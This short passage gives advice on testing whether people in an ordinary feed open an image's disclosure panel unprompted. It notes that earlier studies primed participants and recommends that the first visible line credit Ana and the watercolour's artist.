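Before asking any questions, the tester should let people scroll past the picture in an ordinary feed and record who opens the panel. Feng and colleagues introduced their panels to participants with illustrations, and He and Liu had their participants watch a video, so both studies probably overestimate how much people would notice unprompted. If only two people in a hundred open Ben's panel, the first line next to the picture has to name Ana and the artist of the watercolour.
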